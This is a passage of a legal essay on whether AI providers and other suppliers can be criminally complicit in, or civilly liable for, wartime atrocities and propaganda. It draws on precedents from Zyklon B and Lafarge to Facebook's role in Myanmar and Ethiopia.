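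The other employees have much stronger defenses against a charge of complicity. The safety team knew as much as the managers, but it tried to stop the service and had no power to close the account. An engineer who kept the servers running had probably never heard of the militia.

Suppose instead that only the head of sales made the decision, and the chief executive left the report unread after an assistant told her what was in it. She might be responsible as his superior. The Rome Statute covers civilian superiors who knew about their subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Because the militia is not subordinate to her, the head of sales's complicity would have to count as the subordinate's crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that a superior can be liable for subordinates who aid and abet, but it is not certain that the ICC would.

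The timing of the managers' response also matters. If they had spent three days checking whether the recordings were genuine, a court would be unlikely to treat the delay as complicity, since a film studio might ask for such dialogue. Three weeks of silence after the team had confirmed the broadcasts would be much harder to explain.

### Three common defences

The managers' lawyers would probably first point out that the model is a general-purpose product. No rule exempts such products, and ordinary goods such as trucks and telephones can help people to commit atrocities. But generality does affect the mental element, because selling the same thing to everyone reveals nothing about the seller's attitude to any one buyer. The argument therefore works well for the decision to launch a chatbot, but badly for the decision on 1 March, when the managers were considering one named customer.

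They might then argue that the militia could have used another model, but this is not a complete defence, because courts consider what effect the help had and do not require proof that the crime depended on it. Other models often are available, since capable ones are free to download, and the Chinese operation that OpenAI described already ran some on its own computers. If that were a complete defence, every supplier in a competitive market could avoid responsibility by pointing to the next one.

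The availability of alternatives still bears on whether the effect was substantial. If the militia had ten other accounts producing similar scripts, closing this one might have changed very little. But a court should not assume that a replacement would have been as good. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic continued after Claude refused him, but he had to rely on claims from anonymous sources.

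The strongest of the usual defences is that the provider had only statistical knowledge. Any provider with enough users can be nearly certain that some of them are committing serious crimes. If a provider has 100 million accounts and militias use ten of them to incite killings, the provider may know that such accounts exist, but the chance that any particular account is one of them is one in ten million. This is not knowledge of a crime in any useful sense, because otherwise running a telephone network would be criminal.

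An automated warning does not necessarily change this. Suppose the provider's detector catches nine of the ten militia accounts and wrongly flags one innocent account in every 10,000. It will flag about 10,000 innocent accounts along with the nine militia accounts, so a flagged account has less than a one in a thousand chance of belonging to a militia. An executive who sees only the total number of flags does not know who the criminals are. The provider gains that knowledge when somebody examines the account, as the safety team did, and finds the broadcasts and the deaths.

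An intermediate case is a provider that knows a particular militia is using its model but can't tell which accounts are involved. Under Furundžija, a court could find that the provider had the required knowledge even if it did not know the exact crime. The Rome Statute generally requires awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events, which is a demanding standard. Much would also depend on what the provider could do. If it could stop serving the militia only by cutting off a whole country, including hospitals and journalists, a court would have good reason to hesitate before holding it responsible.

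### Open-weight models

A company that releases an open-weight model usually gives all its help on the day of release. Prosecutors must prove that the company had the required mental element when it gave that help, so what it learns later does not make the release criminal. If it reads in June that a militia is using a model it published in January, it has no account to close. Its failure to act is only an omission, and it would be difficult to identify a criminal-law duty that it had breached.

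When a company releases a model, it can normally predict that some users will do terrible things, but it does not know who they are or what they plan. The purpose test in Article 25(3)(c) is even harder to meet, because releasing a model to the whole world is poor evidence that the company wanted to help one militia.

The company's position changes if it keeps helping the militia, for example if its engineers answer technical questions or adapt the model to a local language at the militia's request. A court would judge each new act by what the engineers knew at the time. A separate business that runs the downloaded model for the militia on its own servers is in the same position as a hosted provider.

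The hardest case is a second release. Suppose the company knows from a UN report that the militia relies on its current model, and that the militia's propagandists are waiting for a new version that writes their language much better. The company publishes the new version anyway because millions of other people would benefit. Under a strict knowledge test, the executives could be accomplices if the new version had a substantial effect on later killings. That would be a surprising result for a public release, and the Perišić judges' requirement of specific direction looks most attractive here. No international court has decided such a case. Judges who reject specific direction could probably still acquit by finding that the improvement made too little difference or that the executives did not know enough about the future crimes.

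Under these rules, a hosted provider that monitors its users and sometimes reacts too slowly faces more risk of complicity than a company that releases a model and never monitors its use. Criminal law bases guilt on knowledge and conduct, so a company's risk of complicity is a poor measure of how much it did to prevent harm.

### Does monitoring increase the risk?

Monitoring creates records that prosecutors can obtain, which gives a cautious lawyer some reason to advise against it. In the case of the flagged account, the lawyer might argue that if the safety team had never looked, the managers would never have received the report and the case against them would collapse.

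Knowledge alone is not a crime, but the managers knew and carried on. If they had closed the account on 2 March, the same report would have been their best evidence that they were not accomplices. Monitoring is dangerous mainly for a company that collects warnings but has nobody with the time or authority to act on them. Wilmshurst and colleagues recommend that technology companies set triggers for escalating problems and procedures for internal inquiries, and take particular care over customers in areas affected by conflict.

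Many legal systems treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case that drew on criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. An executive who hears that a militia is using her model and orders the safety team not to examine the militia's account would meet both requirements. Carelessness without any particular suspicion would meet neither.

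It is less clear how far the ICC would accept wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events, and does not mention wilful blindness. Judges could infer actual awareness from an executive's efforts to avoid a report, since people who do this usually have a good idea of what is in it, but they could not convict her merely because she should have known.

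Some business customers pay for a service under which the provider does not keep their prompts. Offering this service is not wilful blindness in itself, since a hospital or law firm has obvious reasons to want it. But a provider would be wilfully blind if it offered the service to a customer because its safety team had started asking about murders.

A company that does find evidence should be careful about what it deletes. CircleID's account of the ICC policy distinguishes routine deletion for privacy, which remains legitimate, from deliberately destroying evidence to obstruct an investigation. Such destruction is a separate offence under the Rome Statute, so a manager who closed the militia's account in time to avoid complicity could still be prosecuted for deleting its logs to thwart investigators.

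## Have suppliers to warring parties been convicted?

Courts have convicted people who supplied gas, chemicals and weapons for atrocities, and in April 2026 a French court convicted a cement company of financing armed groups in Syria. No court appears to have convicted an AI provider of complicity in an international crime. The cases closest to software involve surveillance systems that French companies sold to Libya and Egypt, and neither has led to a conviction.

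### Zyklon B and bank loans

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that distributed the pesticide Zyklon B. The SS used Zyklon B to murder people at Auschwitz, but it was also an ordinary product for killing lice and other vermin. The prosecution therefore had to prove that the accused knew about the murders.

A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch, described advising officials to kill Jews with gas. Nobody produced the report, and Tesch denied knowing anything. The evidence against his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, was weaker. The court had to infer what Weinbacher knew largely from the fact that he ran the firm while Tesch travelled. It convicted both men, and the British hanged them.

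The court acquitted the third man, a technician named Joachim Drosihn. It gave no written reasons, but its legal adviser had said that knowledge could not make Drosihn guilty unless he was in a position to influence or prevent the supply. By that standard, an engineer who keeps a model's servers running has a good defence even if he has heard what a customer is doing.

An American tribunal at Nuremberg was more lenient in 1949 towards Karl Rasche, a senior executive of Dresdner Bank, which had lent money to SS enterprises that used slave labour. The judges found that Rasche knew how the borrowers would use the money. But they compared a loan to the sale of any other commodity, and declined to treat it as a crime under international law. (They convicted him of other offences, including plunder in occupied countries.)

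Rasche's acquittal is probably the best precedent for a company that sells a general-purpose model, but it is hard to reconcile with the Tesch case, since Zyklon B was a commodity too. Another Nuremberg tribunal had already convicted the industrialist Friedrich Flick in 1947, partly for donating money to the SS, and France's highest court has since held that payments can amount to complicity. These rulings weaken one possible distinction between Rasche and Tesch, which is that gas kills people directly while money only pays for things. Under that distinction, generated text would fall somewhere in between.

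### Chemicals for Iraq and weapons for Liberia

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical is used in the textile industry and is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranians and its own Kurdish population. Van Anraat said he thought the chemical was for textiles, but the Dutch courts did not believe him because of the quantities and the paperwork that disguised the destination.

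In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who had sold Iraq chemicals used to make mustard gas, of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. Appeal judges raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court cut it by six months in 2009 because the case had lasted so long. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew the Iraqi leaders intended to destroy the Kurds as a group.

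The court might not have acquitted him on that charge if he had supplied words. Unlike an order for thiodiglycol, a request for a script calling for the death of every Kurd shows whom the buyer wants to kill.

Guus Kouwenhoven, a Dutch timber merchant, did business in Liberia under President Charles Taylor. In 2006 a court convicted him of breaking an arms embargo but acquitted him of war crimes. Appeal judges acquitted him of all charges in 2008 because they found the evidence unreliable. The Supreme Court ordered a new appeal, and in 2017 the judges hearing it sentenced him to 19 years for complicity in war crimes and for arms trafficking. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018.

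The 2017 judges found that Kouwenhoven had imported weapons for Taylor and provided vehicles, armed staff and a company camp. Under Dutch law, knowingly accepting a considerable chance that Taylor's forces would commit atrocities was enough to establish intent, even if he did not want them to. A provider that offered a militia custom training, technical staff and a stable service would be giving a similar package of help, but without weapons.

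### Which courts can convict a company?

All the accused in these cases were individuals. The Nuremberg tribunals tried the directors of the chemical company IG Farben but not the company itself. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon convicted a newspaper company in 2016, but only of contempt, for publishing details of alleged confidential witnesses.

National laws differ on whether and when a company can be convicted of a crime. A US court can convict a company for a crime that an employee committed within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. French law requires that a governing body or representative committed the offence on the company's behalf. Dutch courts ask whether they can reasonably attribute the conduct to the company. English law traditionally required a guilty person at the very top of the company, although Parliament began to widen that rule in 2023.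 Germany does not convict companies of crimes, but its authorities can impose administrative fines on them. Sweden does not convict companies either, but it can fine a company and confiscate its profits when someone commits a crime in the course of its business.

These differences could decide a case like the flagged militia account. If only the head of sales knew about the broadcasts and kept the account open to earn revenue, a US court could attribute her crime to the company fairly easily. A French court would plainly treat the chief executive as the company's representative, but it would first have to decide whether the head of sales had enough delegated authority to count as one.

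A court that can convict companies still needs jurisdiction over the events. *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026*, by the legal organisation TRIAL International (2026), reports that a Paris appeal court upheld the dismissal of a case against clothing companies over Uyghur forced labour in China. The prosecutor had argued that French courts lacked jurisdiction.

### Lafarge's payments in Syria

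The French cement company Lafarge kept a factory running in northern Syria during the civil war. Other French companies had stopped operating there by July 2012, but Lafarge evacuated only its foreign staff and left its Syrian employees to run the plant. According to JusticeInfo's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), intermediaries then negotiated with Islamic State and two other armed groups for raw materials and safe passage. The Paris Criminal Court found that Lafarge had paid the groups nearly €5.6 million in 2013 and 2014.

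On 13 April 2026 the court convicted Lafarge and eight individuals of financing terrorism, and the company and four former executives of violating sanctions. It gave Lafarge the maximum fine of €1.125 million for the financing and sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison. According to *The Lafarge case* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 3 December 2026), everyone convicted has appealed.

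The defence said that the armed groups had extorted the money. The judges replied that Lafarge could have closed the plant once it learned of their demands, and that it had benefited from the arrangement. *An unprecedented verdict* (Kiefer and Lavite, 2026) explains that the court accepted that the defendants wanted profit and did not share the groups' ideology, but held that knowing what the groups were doing was enough to prove intent. Kiefer and Lavite work for two organisations that helped bring the case.

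The judges also rejected the argument that a separate Syrian subsidiary was responsible, because the parent company controlled the subsidiary's finances and strategy. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI company that sold a model through a foreign subsidiary while its head office made the decisions.

The offence of financing terrorism does not suit the case of an AI provider well, however. Lafarge paid the armed groups, whereas a militia that subscribes to an AI tool pays the provider. Prosecutors in a financing case also do not have to connect the money to a particular attack, or even show that an attack took place.

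The separate inquiry into whether Lafarge was complicit in crimes against humanity is more relevant. In 2019 the Paris Court of Appeal threw out that charge because the payments had an economic purpose and Lafarge did not intend to take part in such crimes. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, reversed the decision in September 2021. It held that knowingly transferring millions of dollars to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose could be enough for complicity, even if the company did not share the organisation's aims.

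This is close to the knowledge test that the Yugoslavia tribunal used. But the judges were deciding whether the charge could stand, not whether Lafarge was guilty. They also had in mind a group whose whole purpose was criminal. A national army that commits some atrocities does not fit that description, so its suppliers could argue that the ruling does not settle their case.

The Cour de cassation confirmed the complicity charge in January 2024, and the investigation was still open in December 2026. In the United States, Lafarge pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organisations and agreed to pay $778 million. TRIAL International points out that this plea did not address complicity in international crimes.

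### The Lundin trial in Sweden

Swedish prosecutors accuse two former executives of Lundin Oil, Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, of complicity in war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. According to ThePrint, the prosecutors say the company asked the Sudanese government to secure a potential oilfield, knowing that this would mean seizing the area by force. The army and allied militias then attacked civilians. Both men deny the charges.

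This case is more about asking someone else to use force than about supplying a tool. It would apply more closely to a provider that encouraged a government to run an unlawful operation than to one that only sold the government a model. But the Swedish judges will have to decide how much executives must know about distant violence by others to be held responsible, and their ruling may also offer guidance on businesses whose requests sound harmless on paper.

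Arab News' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan* (2026) reports that prosecutors want ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter. They also want the company, now called Orrön Energy, to forfeit alleged profits. Orrön's *Åklagarens yrkande av förverkande av ekonomiska fördelar i Sudanprocessen har ökat* (2023) puts the claim at about 2.38 billion kronor, which the company strongly disputes.

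The trial opened in September 2023, after an investigation that lasted more than a decade, and the hearings ended in May 2026. The judges had planned to rule on 3 December. The Stockholm District Court announced in *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026) that the judgment was postponed to 17 February 2027 because the judges had not finished writing it.

### Surveillance systems for Libya and Egypt

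In 2007 the French company Amesys contracted to supply Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with EAGLE, a system that intercepted communications and analysed the data. FIDH, an international human rights federation, and its French member organisation filed the first complaint in 2011. FIDH's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya* describes Libyans who told French judges that the security services had monitored, identified, arrested and then tortured them.

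FIDH says that Amesys knew Libya would use the system against the opposition. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*, the company responded that it made the deal when France and other Western countries were seeking better relations with Gaddafi. That may explain why the French government did not object, but it reveals little about what the company's managers thought a police state would do with intercepted emails.

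Investigating judges charged Amesys, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture in 2021. In 2022, the Paris Court of Appeal cancelled the charges against the employees but upheld the rest. The judges finished their investigation in September 2025. When TRIAL International published its review in April 2026, the judges had not yet decided whether to send the case to trial.

The second case concerns Nexa Technologies, a successor to Amesys, and a surveillance system sold to Egypt in 2014. In 2021, French judges charged several managers and then the company with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances. TRIAL International (2024) reported that a key witness had since given evidence, but it is unclear whether the charges still stand.

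Amesys is a better analogy for an AI provider than a chemical trader is, because its product processed information and other people carried out the violence. The product also had legitimate uses, since police in many countries lawfully intercept communications. But Amesys sold a specialised system to a security service whose identity it knew. A company that builds a propaganda system for an intelligence agency would be in much the same position.

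The two products also contribute to crimes differently. Prosecutors in the Amesys case have to show that the system helped the security services find people whom they then tortured. In a case about a fake evacuation notice, a prosecutor would have to show that people saw the notice, believed it and followed it. If the company's model were used to forge intercepted messages that made a real person look like a militant, the link between the model's output and the harm to the victim would be much more like the one in the Amesys case.

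Evidence may be easier to find in an AI case. Some of the most important documents about EAGLE came from Gaddafi's security services and did not emerge until 2016, five years after the first complaint. In 2023 the parties were still arguing over whether an expert should examine what the system could do. If the provider hosts the model, investigators could start from its records instead of relying on documents that may become available only if the customer's government falls.

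### From chemicals to generated text

None of the convictions depended on the product having only one use. Tesch sold a pesticide and van Anraat an industrial chemical. A specialised product makes a supplier's knowledge easier to prove, but the quantity and pattern of orders can also help prove it. For example, a user who asks a model for one death threat to a prisoner may be writing a novel, but that explanation is almost certainly wrong if the user asks for 5,000, each with a real prisoner's name and home town.

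The convicted suppliers also dealt with customers they could identify. A provider with a defence contract can do the same, but one whose chatbot is open to anyone with an email address cannot, at least until someone examines a suspicious account. The precedents fit open-weight models even less well, because van Anraat sent repeated shipments to one known government, whereas anyone can download the weights.

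The precedents apply most directly to hosted services when a provider continues to serve a customer after a warning. Lafarge's managers knew whom they were paying and kept the factory open. A provider that keeps a known militia's account open makes a similar choice, and it can usually stop at lower cost than a company with a factory in a war zone. The Lafarge judges' answer to the extortion defence would therefore apply even more strongly to a provider that claimed it had no choice.

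Bechrakis (2026) argues in *Code of War* that international criminal law should account for upstream contributions to military decisions, including the design of AI systems and the limits built into them. Existing convictions offer little support for basing guilt on design alone, because they all depended on what the accused knew about a particular customer. A poorly designed safeguard is usually evidence of carelessness rather than such knowledge.

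These precedents are hardest to apply to the effect of generated text. Investigators can link mustard gas to a wound, but it is much harder to prove that a video persuaded a soldier to kill. Prosecutors don't have to prove such an effect when publishing the words is itself the crime. In March 2025 a Helsinki court convicted Yan Petrovsky, deputy commander of the Russian paramilitary unit Rusich, of several war crimes, including denying quarter by posting on social media that the unit would take no prisoners. He has appealed, according to TRIAL International. If an AI executive had knowingly helped him write and publish that post, prosecutors could charge her with complicity without proving that any soldier acted on it.

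## What legal consequences followed Facebook's role in Myanmar and Ethiopia?

No court has held Facebook liable for its part in the violence in Myanmar or Ethiopia. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, won the main American lawsuit in April 2026. In 2025 it failed to get a Kenyan lawsuit thrown out at an early stage. Only some of the lessons apply to AI providers, because Facebook carried and recommended messages that other people had written, whereas an AI model generates the messages itself.

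### Myanmar's military on Facebook

In August 2017, Myanmar's military launched what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine State, home to many of the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority. The military said it was fighting an insurgent group that had attacked police and army posts. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the International Court of Justice's November 2026 judgment, the judges accepted that at least 10,000 people were killed, about 392 villages were wholly or partly destroyed, and more than 700,000 Rohingya were driven into Bangladesh.

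The military also ran an information operation on Facebook. According to *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026), the judges examined a network of 43 pages that the military ran or had links to. The commander-in-chief's office alone had about 2.9 million followers. Between July and December 2017, 36 of the pages published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech, which described the Rohingya as animals and as a threat to Buddhism's existence.

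In 2018 Facebook traced apparently independent pages about beauty and entertainment to Myanmar's military. The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which collects evidence for future trials, reported in 2024 that pages in the military's network shared administrators and often posted identical material within minutes of each other. The New York Times reported in 2018 that military intelligence had also used Facebook to warn Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack and Muslims of an imminent Buddhist one.

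### What Facebook knew and did

According to a Reuters investigation, only two of Facebook's reviewers spoke Burmese in early 2015, when Facebook already had millions of users in Myanmar. The company expanded this group to about 100 by the end of 2018, after most of the Rohingya had fled.

A UN fact-finding mission said in September 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate in Myanmar, where Facebook was the internet for most users. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective, partly based on its own experience. It had reported four times a post attacking a human rights defender, and each time Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules.

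In August 2018, a year after the violence began, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages with almost 12 million followers between them, and banned Myanmar's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. It removed hundreds more pages and accounts by the end of the year. In November it published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, and accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

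These facts would support a claim of negligence better than a criminal charge. Facebook had received general warnings about hate speech for years, but it is less clear that anyone there knew in 2017 that the military was behind the disguised pages. Knowledge would be easier to show for the commander-in-chief's own page, because it carried his name and journalists were reporting what his troops were doing. A prosecutor would still have to connect posts on that page to particular crimes.

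### The genocide judgment

The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in 2019. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. The court had never before found a state responsible for that crime, as van den Berg and Deutsch (2026) noted in *World court finds Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya population*. The court's judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), discusses the "Facebook military network" in eight of its more than 640 paragraphs.

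The judges treated the hate speech campaign as part of the circumstantial evidence that Myanmar intended to destroy the Rohingya. They found that the campaign and a history of discriminatory laws had created an atmosphere "conducive to the violence". But they voted 14 to one to reject the separate claim of direct and public incitement to genocide. According to Solomon, they accepted that the posts encouraged violence and hatred, but were not satisfied that the posts were made with genocidal intent or directly called for genocide.

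This part of the judgment would help a company accused of assisting the campaign. If the posts were not incitement to genocide, nobody could be an accomplice to incitement by publishing them. Publishing them could still make someone an accomplice to the genocide itself, but a finding that the posts contributed to a hostile atmosphere is far from proof that they had a substantial effect on any killing.

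The court's orders apply only to Myanmar, not Facebook. Myanmar must investigate suspects, let displaced Rohingya return safely, and give back their property or pay compensation. It has two years to report on restitution and compensation. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026) quotes a government spokeswoman's objection. The six dissenting judges did not doubt that the military had committed serious abuses, but they thought it might have aimed to expel the Rohingya or punish them collectively.

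### The American class action

In December 2021 a Rohingya refugee sued Meta in a California state court for negligence and for supplying a defective product. She sought at least $150 billion on behalf of a class of Rohingya. Meta moved the case to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the first complaint but allowed an amended one. The amended complaint added claims for negligent design and for aiding and abetting others' wrongs. The judge dismissed it permanently because the refugee had sued too late.

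On 28 April 2026, three Ninth Circuit appeal judges upheld the dismissal in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) on a different ground. They relied on Section 230, a US statute that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

Because the case had never reached trial, the judges assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The plaintiffs said that Facebook ranked posts by how much users engaged with them, which favoured hateful posts. They said the resulting likes and comments then encouraged people to write more hateful posts. They also said that people in Myanmar could post in Burmese but could report a post only through an English interface.

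Section 230 protects a defendant if it provides an interactive computer service, if the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and if the information came from someone else. Both sides agreed that Meta met the first condition. The plaintiffs disputed the second, arguing that they were suing over the design of a product. The judges replied that recommending posts is publishing under their court's precedents, and that the alleged harm came from the posts' content. They contrasted the case with *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which a Snapchat filter allegedly encouraged speeding, a danger that did not depend on anything another user had written.

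On the third condition, the judges compared Facebook to a set of "blank text boxes". They reasoned that Meta had not told users what to write, and that its algorithm boosted whatever attracted engagement without singling out attacks on the Rohingya. They therefore concluded that Meta had not contributed to what made the posts unlawful.

The plaintiffs also asked the court to apply Myanmar's law on immunity. Their expert could not find any case in Myanmar about a social media company, and the judges held that the country's law did not sufficiently reflect its interest in protecting its people from such content.

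The claim about the English reporting tool might have fared better, since in 2025 the same court had held that Section 230 did not bar a similar claim against Twitter. But the plaintiffs forfeited it by mentioning it only once in their opening brief and not defending it in their reply.

All three judges thought their court had interpreted Section 230 too broadly. Marsha Berzon, joined by William Fletcher, wrote that she would have held that Section 230 did not bar the claims if precedent had not bound her. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described a platform's decisions about how to order and display posts as expressive. Another appeals court then reasoned in *Anderson v. TikTok* that a platform's recommendations are its own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. Berzon wanted the full Ninth Circuit to follow that reasoning.

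Ryan Nelson agreed that the court should reconsider its approach to algorithms, but thought this was the wrong case for that. He described Facebook's 2009 algorithm as primitive and not tailored to individual users, although Berzon pointed out that the complaint alleged some personalised recommendations. Nelson also doubted that Facebook is a "product", and expected the product claims to fail for that reason even without Section 230.

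Law professor Eric Goldman (2026) criticises the separate opinions in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, and thinks the facts looked like a straightforward case for immunity. He is right about the result under existing precedents, and none of the three judges disagreed. But two of them applied a rule they would have rejected if free to choose, so the ruling is a weak guide to what other courts will do. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

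The lawsuit produced no finding about what Facebook knew or whether its algorithm contributed to the violence, because every claim, including aiding and abetting, failed before anyone had to present evidence.

### Who could see the deleted posts?

When Facebook removed the military's pages, it also took evidence out of public view, though it said it had preserved the data. In 2020 The Gambia, preparing its case against Myanmar, asked a federal court in Washington to order Facebook to hand over the material. Facebook objected under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law that generally bars service providers from disclosing the contents of their users' communications.

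Zia Faruqui, a magistrate judge, ruled for The Gambia in September 2021. Robertson reported in *Judge orders Facebook to hand over Myanmar officials’ hate posts* that Faruqui found it "rich with irony" that Facebook presented itself as a defender of privacy. A more senior judge set aside part of the order that December.

Facebook began voluntarily giving data to the UN investigative mechanism, whose reports the International Court of Justice later considered as evidence. If the company had deleted the posts in a routine clean-up, neither the court nor the UN could have recovered them from Facebook.

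### London, Washington and the ICC

In December 2021, lawyers in London wrote to Facebook's British subsidiary to announce a parallel claim for Rohingya living outside the United States. No English court appears to have ruled on it.

In January 2025, Maung Sawyeddollah, a Rohingya activist supported by human rights groups, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, to investigate whether Meta had misled investors about its role in the violence. This kind of complaint avoids the problem of causation because the regulator has to prove that the company made false or misleading statements, not that a post led to a killing. But any penalty would punish Meta for deceiving investors and would do little for the Rohingya. The Commission does not appear to have taken any public action.

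The ICC has been investigating crimes against the Rohingya since 2019. Myanmar is not a member, but Bangladesh is, so the court can examine crimes that drove people across the border. In November 2024 the prosecutor requested an arrest warrant for Min Aung Hlaing for deportation and persecution. Prosecutors have not publicly accused anyone at Facebook. They would struggle to prove that its managers meant to help the military, although Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute might require only that the managers knew what the military intended.

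### The Ethiopian case in Kenya

During Ethiopia's Tigray war of 2020 to 2022, people posted threats on Facebook against Meareg Amare Abrha, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. The Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025) links his 2021 murder to posts that gave his home address. His son, Abrham Meareg, accuses Meta of failing to take the posts down.

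A link between posts and killings is easier to investigate in the Ethiopian case than in Myanmar, because the Ethiopian posts were about one man. A court could ask who killed him, whether the killers had read the posts, and whether they would have found him anyway. It could also compare when Facebook learned of the posts with when he died.

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian living in Kenya who says he was also a target of hateful posts, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They base the case on the Kenyan constitution, including its rights to life, dignity and equality. They argue that Facebook's algorithm recommended incitement and war propaganda, that the company treated African users worse than others, and that its failure to enforce its own Community Standards was unfair administrative action. allAfrica's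 *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta* reports that they want a $2.4 billion fund for victims.

In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Meta asked the High Court of Kenya to strike out the case. It argued that it was a Delaware corporation with no employees in Kenya, that the events had happened in Ethiopia, and that the Kenyan constitution did not apply abroad. It also relied on its terms of service, which send disputes to courts in California. The plaintiffs replied that their claim was about human rights, not a contract. They also pointed out that moderators in Nairobi had reviewed posts from much of sub-Saharan Africa. Meta acknowledged using a contractor there but said the work had ended in March 2023.

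Judge Lawrence Mugambi rejected Meta's application on 3 April 2025. He held that the High Court could consider whether acts or omissions by moderators in Kenya had affected human rights in other countries. He also referred the case to the Chief Justice, who was to appoint at least three judges to hear it. The questions he identified included how far platforms should answer for human rights violations involving AI, and whether Meta's algorithms deliberately treated some regions differently.

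The plaintiffs had a low threshold to meet, because Kenyan judges strike out a case only if it is plainly hopeless. Mugambi did not decide the disputed facts. Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025) reports that Meta immediately asked for permission to appeal. Amnesty has joined the case in support of the plaintiffs. The Kenyan courts do not appear to have ruled since on whether Meta violated anyone's rights.

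The plaintiffs in Kenya got further than the Rohingya plaintiffs did in California, mainly because the Kenyan court did not apply Section 230. A judgment against Meta might still be difficult to enforce. The company argued that a Kenyan court could not implement the changes the plaintiffs want to Meta's algorithm and moderation.

### From platforms to model providers

Facebook's best defence in the United States was that other people had written the posts. An AI provider would find this harder to argue. If a Burmese officer had asked a chatbot for 200 posts about the Rohingya, the idea would have been his, but the model would have written most of the words. The Ninth Circuit also stressed that Facebook did not suggest what users should write, whereas chatbots constantly do. A model that writes the text is clearly not comparable to a blank text box, but American courts have yet to settle how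 far Section 230 covers AI output.

A provider has a better defence on distribution. Facebook gave the military millions of followers, and its algorithm allegedly pushed hateful posts towards people who had not asked for them. A company that only supplies a model does neither, and it cannot take down a post about someone like Professor Meareg, because the post is on another company's service. (A company that owns both the chatbot and the social network, as with Grok on X, cannot rely on this distinction.)

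The closest equivalent to a harmful recommendation is when a model makes a message worse than the user intended. Suppose a village official asks for a post about a dispute over grazing land, and the model adds that a local minority is poisoning the wells. The official didn't invent that claim, so a victim could blame the provider for the content itself. If the official had asked for a rumour about poison, the provider's role would be closer to that of a ghostwriter.

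A platform can show who ran a page, when they posted and how many people saw it, while a hosted model provider has the prompts. In the genocide case, the claim of incitement failed partly because intent was not proven. A prompt asking for a message that did not openly call for killing but would make villagers want to kill every Rohingya would have been strong evidence of that intent. It would also have shown how its author expected readers to understand the coded language.

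Obtaining such prompts could be as difficult as obtaining the deleted posts. It is unclear whether the Stored Communications Act protects a user's conversation with the company's own model. Providers may also delete prompts after a set period, often long before a war ends and lawyers request them. The Rohingya plaintiffs knew which platform had carried the posts, but the first judge still found that they had sued too late. Victims of AI-generated propaganda may not learn for years, if ever, which model wrote it.

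Facebook's shortage of Burmese-language reviewers is probably the most direct warning for AI providers. A model can write fluently in a language that nobody on the company's safety team can read, and its safeguards may be much weaker in that language than in English. In a negligence claim, a court could reasonably ask why the company offered the service in a country at war without being able to check how people used it. The warning also applies to reporting channels, because outsiders who find a militia's AI-generated posts need a way to tell the company.

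Facebook was so dominant in Myanmar that most users had no comparable place to reach the public, and removing the military's pages therefore reduced its reach. Closing a military's chatbot account may achieve much less, because the military can usually find another model.

The Kenyan ruling could also affect AI companies that outsource safety work. OpenAI used workers in Kenya to label violent and abusive text for a safety filter. Their employer, Sama, had also moderated content for Facebook. A victim might argue that this work gives Kenyan courts jurisdiction over claims about harmful text the filter later missed. The connection would be weaker than in the Facebook case, because the Kenyan workers helped train a general system and never saw the message that caused the harm. The connection would be much stronger if reviewers in Nairobi had read a militia's prompts and left its account open.

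## Can victims sue an AI provider?

Victims can sue an AI provider over a wartime information operation, but no court appears to have ordered a provider to pay for one. A civil claim requires less proof than a prosecution, because claimants usually have to show only that their account is more likely true than not. But they also need a law that gives them a right to sue, and they must link the model's output to their injury, which is usually the hardest part.

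### Cisco v. Doe

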